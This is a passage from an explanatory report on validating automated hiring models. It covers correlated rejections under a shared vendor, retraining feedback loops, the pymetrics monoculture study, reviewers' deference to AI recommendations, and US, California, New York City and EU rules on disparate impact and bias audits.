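| Passed bias audit | Whether groups are selected at similar rates | Whether the people selected do better work |
| Résumé pairs with a known better candidate | Whether the model notices listed qualifications | Whether those qualifications matter in the job |
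| Rewording and repeat tests | Whether the score is stable | Whether a stable score predicts anything |
| Correlation with later performance | Whether scores predict how well people work | Whether managers hire better when they have the scores |
| Randomised experiment | Whether hiring improves with the model | Whether it would do so in other jobs |

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person who was hired above a randomly chosen person who wasn't. It is .50 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect match with past decisions. A model can get a fairly high AUC just by checking a basic requirement. Suppose half of the office's 200 applicants lack a required licence, and the office hires eight of the other 100. A model that checks only for the licence will rank those eight above the 100 unlicensed applicants and tie them with the remaining 92. Counting each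 tie as half, its AUC is (100 + 46) / 192 = .76, although it can't distinguish between licensed applicants.

Agreement with recruiters is useful to an employer that has already validated its recruiters' scores and wants to produce similar ones more cheaply.

A bias audit typically compares the rates at which a model selects people from different groups. An employer also needs to test the model's validity, meaning how well it predicts job performance. Given enough applicants, a lottery would pass the audit even though its validity would be zero. A valid model can also fail the audit if the groups in the applicant pool differ in the experience the job requires.

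## Why does validity evidence matter more once selection is automated?

An untested model may choose no worse than the managers it replaces, most of whom were also untested. But when one model replaces many managers, its mistakes affect every applicant in the same way, and the employer loses some of the information that could have revealed those mistakes.

### Errors that no longer vary

Suppose Ana would do well at front-desk work and applies to five benefits offices. Each office has its own recruiter, who has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If the recruiters' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject her is .30⁵, or about 0.2%. If the offices instead share a model that wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants, all five reject the same people, and her chance of being rejected everywhere is 30%.

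Each office loses the same share of good applicants either way, so it has little reason to notice the difference. Applicants do have reason to notice it, because a second application no longer gives them a second chance. Real recruiters share some preferences, so their mistakes are never fully unrelated, and the real difference is smaller than in this example.

Using a single model also removes the variation that researchers use to find mistakes. When some managers are more lenient than others, they hire people whom the strict ones would turn down, and researchers can see how those people perform. If one model applies the same cut-off to everybody, this evidence no longer arises by accident, and the employer has to hire a few low scorers on purpose to get it.

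### A loop over two hiring rounds

When an employer retrains a model on decisions that the model influenced, an early mistake can grow. In the earlier example of two colleges, the vendor counted everyone without an offer as a "no", so the model favored North College, even though South College applicants did better in interviews.

Suppose the office now lets that model choose the next 40 interviewees from a similar pool, then retrains it on both rounds.

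| | North College | South College |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: invited by recruiters, of 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Round 1: offers | 5 | 3 |
| Offers per applicant after round 1 | 5% | 3% |
| Round 2: invited by the model, of 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Round 2: expected offers | 6.7 | 0 |
| Offers per applicant after both rounds | 5.8% | 1.5% |

After the first round, North College applicants seemed 1.7 times as likely to get an offer as South College applicants. After the second, they seemed 3.9 times as likely, although the office had learned nothing new about South College applicants, who were all labeled "no" in that round because the model invited none of them.

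The vendor can stop this particular loop by training only on people who were interviewed. The first-round pass rates were 17% for North College and 30% for South College, so the model would then prefer South College. But the 30% is based on only ten people. If 30% is the true rate, there was a 15% chance that one or none of the ten would pass. In that case, the model would have ranked South College below North College, invited nobody from it and never collected the data that could correct the error.

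Mistakes in an applicant group's favour don't last as long as mistakes against it. If the model overrates a group, the office interviews its members, sees more of them fail and lowers their scores at the next retraining. Mistakes against a group can persist even if nobody involved is biased. Li and colleagues' exploring model adds a bonus for applicants whose scores are uncertain, which is designed to prevent this.

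How quickly a feedback loop changes a model depends on how much old data the vendor keeps and how many people get interviews some other way, such as through referrals. Li and colleagues saw no sign that their models learned much in 16 months, so a model with a large initial data set may change slowly. The benefits office's data set is small, so a single round could change its model a great deal.

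### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when many employers use the same vendor. The researchers obtained records from pymetrics, one of the vendors in the 2019 survey of hiring tools, under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the research. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

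Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 received a recommendation. On average, 42% of applications did not receive one. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a rejection, because recruiters have little time for the rest when a position has 2,404 applications.

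The training label was therefore whether someone already worked in the job, which mainly reflects whom managers had hired and who had stayed. The label could also contain information about performance, because the employer chose which employees to include and might have picked its best. But the comparison group was random people rather than weaker performers in the same job, so a model could succeed by detecting anything that made the staff play differently from other people, such as their age, whether or not it helped them do the work.

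US agencies usually look for adverse impact with the "four-fifths rule", which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. A ratio below .80 is a warning sign if the gap is also statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest pooled ratio, for Black applicants, is .90, which is above the .80 threshold.

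Pooling results across jobs can hide large gaps within a single job. Suppose the model for one job recommends 40% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, and the model for another recommends 65% of Black applicants and 55% of White applicants. If each group's applicants split evenly between the two jobs, the pooled rates are 52.5% and 57.5%. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is then .91, although it is .67 in the first job. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and against Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

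The percentages of positions are adjusted for the false alarms expected when testing hundreds of positions. Without that adjustment, they would be 17.6% and 8.5%. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did, so Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts to be too low. The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove them from each model before using it.

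Unequal selection rates alone don't show whether a model is valid. A model could recommend fewer Black applicants because the games measure something the job requires, or because they measure something irrelevant on which the groups differ. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance and did not measure validity.

They also counted how often applicants were turned down for every position they applied to. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If every application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. A more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rejection rate, also gives lower figures than the actual ones at every number of applications.

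Part of the explanation is that 42 models served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers sharing a model could get the same score twice. Few applicants were in that position, though. More often, different models scored the applicant, but pymetrics reused the same game results for up to 330 days, and the models gave those results similar weights.

The excess over independent decisions is real, but some of it would probably exist without a shared vendor, because some applicants are better than others and competent recruiters working separately would turn down many of the same people. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejections in it were about as common as independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which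 removes the quality differences that would make good recruiters agree.

Whether repeated rejection is a problem therefore depends largely on validity. If the games predict performance, many of the people rejected ten times were poor candidates for those jobs, but if they don't, the same irrelevant results excluded them every time. A simulation makes it less likely that these people were simply unemployable. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 of its past applicants with 495 models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But applicants would have to try 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

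### Will a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Many employers have a person review the model's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They also ran an experiment to test whether reviewers correct a biased model.

The 528 participants completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each task they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. The résumés had similar work histories, and names and memberships signalled whether each man was White, Black, Asian or Hispanic. Some participants' tasks came with recommendations from a simulated AI. In the moderate version, the recommendations either matched or reversed the preferences that the researchers had measured in three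 real language models. In the severe version, the AI recommended only White candidates or only non-White ones.

Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the recommendations matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Participants with hiring experience didn't seem to be influenced any less, and in some conditions the recommendations influenced even people who thought them poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by up to 13%, which is far too little to offset strongly skewed recommendations.

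Using the AI's recommendation to break a tie was reasonable in this experiment, because the candidates were about equally qualified. Reviewers also saw at most four tasks each, so they had little chance to notice a pattern in the recommendations. Wilson and colleagues have good evidence that reviewers' choices reproduce such a pattern when candidates are similarly qualified, but reviewers might resist a recommendation for someone plainly weaker.

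Reviewers can also err by trusting a model too little. At the 15 firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied, recruiters who more often overrode a useful test hired people who left sooner. Reviewers told to "use your judgement" still can't know how much weight to give a score without evidence of how well it predicts performance.

Recruiters' deference to a model also affects the data used to train the next one. In Cowgill's experiment, recruiters agreed with the model much more often when they knew its decision. A vendor that retrains on decisions recruiters made while they could see the score is partly training the model on its own output. If the vendor then tests the new model by its agreement with recruiters, the model will seem to have improved. An employer can avoid this by having recruiters record their own judgement before they see the score.

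### The case for one system

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that, with the right records, discrimination by an algorithm is easier to detect than discrimination by people. A manager who turned down an applicant last year may not remember why, or may give a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. With a model, an auditor can change one fact about the same applicant and see whether the score changes.

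The pymetrics study supports this argument. Nobody could ask the recruiters at 156 companies to reconsider 939 people for hundreds of jobs, but the models did so using the same stored game results. Its worrying findings about repeated rejection and individual positions were possible only because one vendor held comparable records for everyone.

Errors can also be easier to correct once selection is automated. If ten managers each mark down South College applicants by a different amount, the benefits office has to find the problem ten times and persuade ten people to change. With a model, it can change the training label or a weight once, and the correction applies to every later applicant. Validation also takes less work per decision. A study of a few hundred hires is too large to justify for one manager's interviews, but a vendor could study 780 people by pooling five hires from each of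 156 employers. That would be enough to estimate how well its models work on average, though not how well each one works.

These are strong reasons to prefer a model to untested managers if the model has been tested, but weaker ones if it hasn't, because being able to inspect a system helps only if someone does it and knows what to look for. An auditor who has only the scores can find unequal selection rates but can't tell whether the scores are related to the work. Inspection is also difficult because few vendors have given independent researchers data like pymetrics's. Some newer screening tools give the same CV different scores on different occasions, so repeating a decision is less informative than it was with the game-based models.

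### Job-relatedness as a defence in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US federal law against employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII covers disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice excludes one group more than another, even if the employer didn't intend it. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a pass on an intelligence test, and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job.

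The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, explains that a disparate-impact case now has three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

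Employers therefore need validity evidence only as a defence, after the applicant has shown a disparity. Title VII doesn't otherwise require selection methods to be valid, so an employer whose model has no validity but selects every group at the same rate never has to produce that evidence.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, set out what the defence should contain. They treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The employer can validate it by showing that scores correlate with important parts of the work, that the procedure's content represents the job, or that it measures a characteristic that matters for performance. The guidelines don't require a validation study where there is no adverse impact.

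In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid such results. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court found that the city had violated Title VII by doing so. The office also objects to the burden of validation, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that correlates scores with performance.

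Under the office's reading, aptitude tests and similar procedures are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A vendor might meet that standard by explaining that it trained its model on successful staff, without checking whether its scores correlate with performance. Courts may not accept this reading, because a presumption in the employer's favour is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement that the employer "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related. Congress amended the statute in 1991 partly to put the burden of proof on employers.

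### Federal retreat and private lawsuits

The opinion followed Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected to the EEOC's enforcement plan, citing the growing use of AI tools that can be biased.

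The Guidelines seem likely to be rescinded soon. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a proposal to rescind them among the agency's plans for the coming year. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal was under White House review in October. The Guidelines were still in effect in June, and sending a proposal for review doesn't repeal them. OPM has already removed them from its rules for federal hiring, but it kept the requirements that selection methods be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis, so federal managers still need some evidence of validity.

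Title VII is still in force. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. Applicants can bring those claims themselves. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination, which a separate statute covers. Under that statute, employers defend against disparate-impact claims by showing that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

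The best-known private case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns a vendor whose software screens applicants for many employers. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He claims the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In 2024 the court accepted that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent, and in 2025 it let the age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40.

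Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026. The claims in the case include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law. The judge called Workday's argument that California's civil rights laws didn't apply "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. These rulings decide whether the case can proceed, not whether the software discriminated. If the disparate impact claims reach trial, Workday may have to show how its scores relate to the jobs.

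### Validity evidence and bias audits under other laws

Newer laws on automated hiring mostly require employers or vendors to check for bias, keep records or inform applicants. The table compares them with the federal rules.

| Law | Validity evidence | Bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Part of the employer's defence once an applicant shows disparate impact | Not required |
| Uniform Guidelines | Required where a procedure has adverse impact | Not required, but employers must keep selection records |
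| California's rules on automated decisions | Part of the employer's defence | Not required, but testing counts as evidence |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Not required | Required within the year before use |
| EU AI Act | Accuracy must be stated, without a requirement to predict job performance | Training data must be checked for bias |

California's rules took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law to automated systems, including those that a vendor runs for an employer, and require employers to keep the data for four years. If a system has an adverse impact, the employer needs to show that the system is job-related, much as under Title VII. A court can also consider whether the employer tested for bias, and how well. Because these are state rules, they still apply even though federal agencies have retreated.

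New York City's law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent auditor to calculate selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require evidence that the tool predicts anything. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's sample calculation seems to merge a vendor's data across employers and positions. An audit done that way would have reported a ratio of .90 for pymetrics's Black applicants and missed the positions with adverse impact. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers have discretion over whether it covers them.

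The EU AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for bias, design the systems for human oversight and state each system's accuracy in its instructions. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs, which is the loop in the two-college example. Providers must also help human overseers stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. But the Act doesn't specify what a hiring model should predict accurately, which seems to let a provider report how well its model reproduces recruiters' decisions.

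These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so employers can't rely on the original date.
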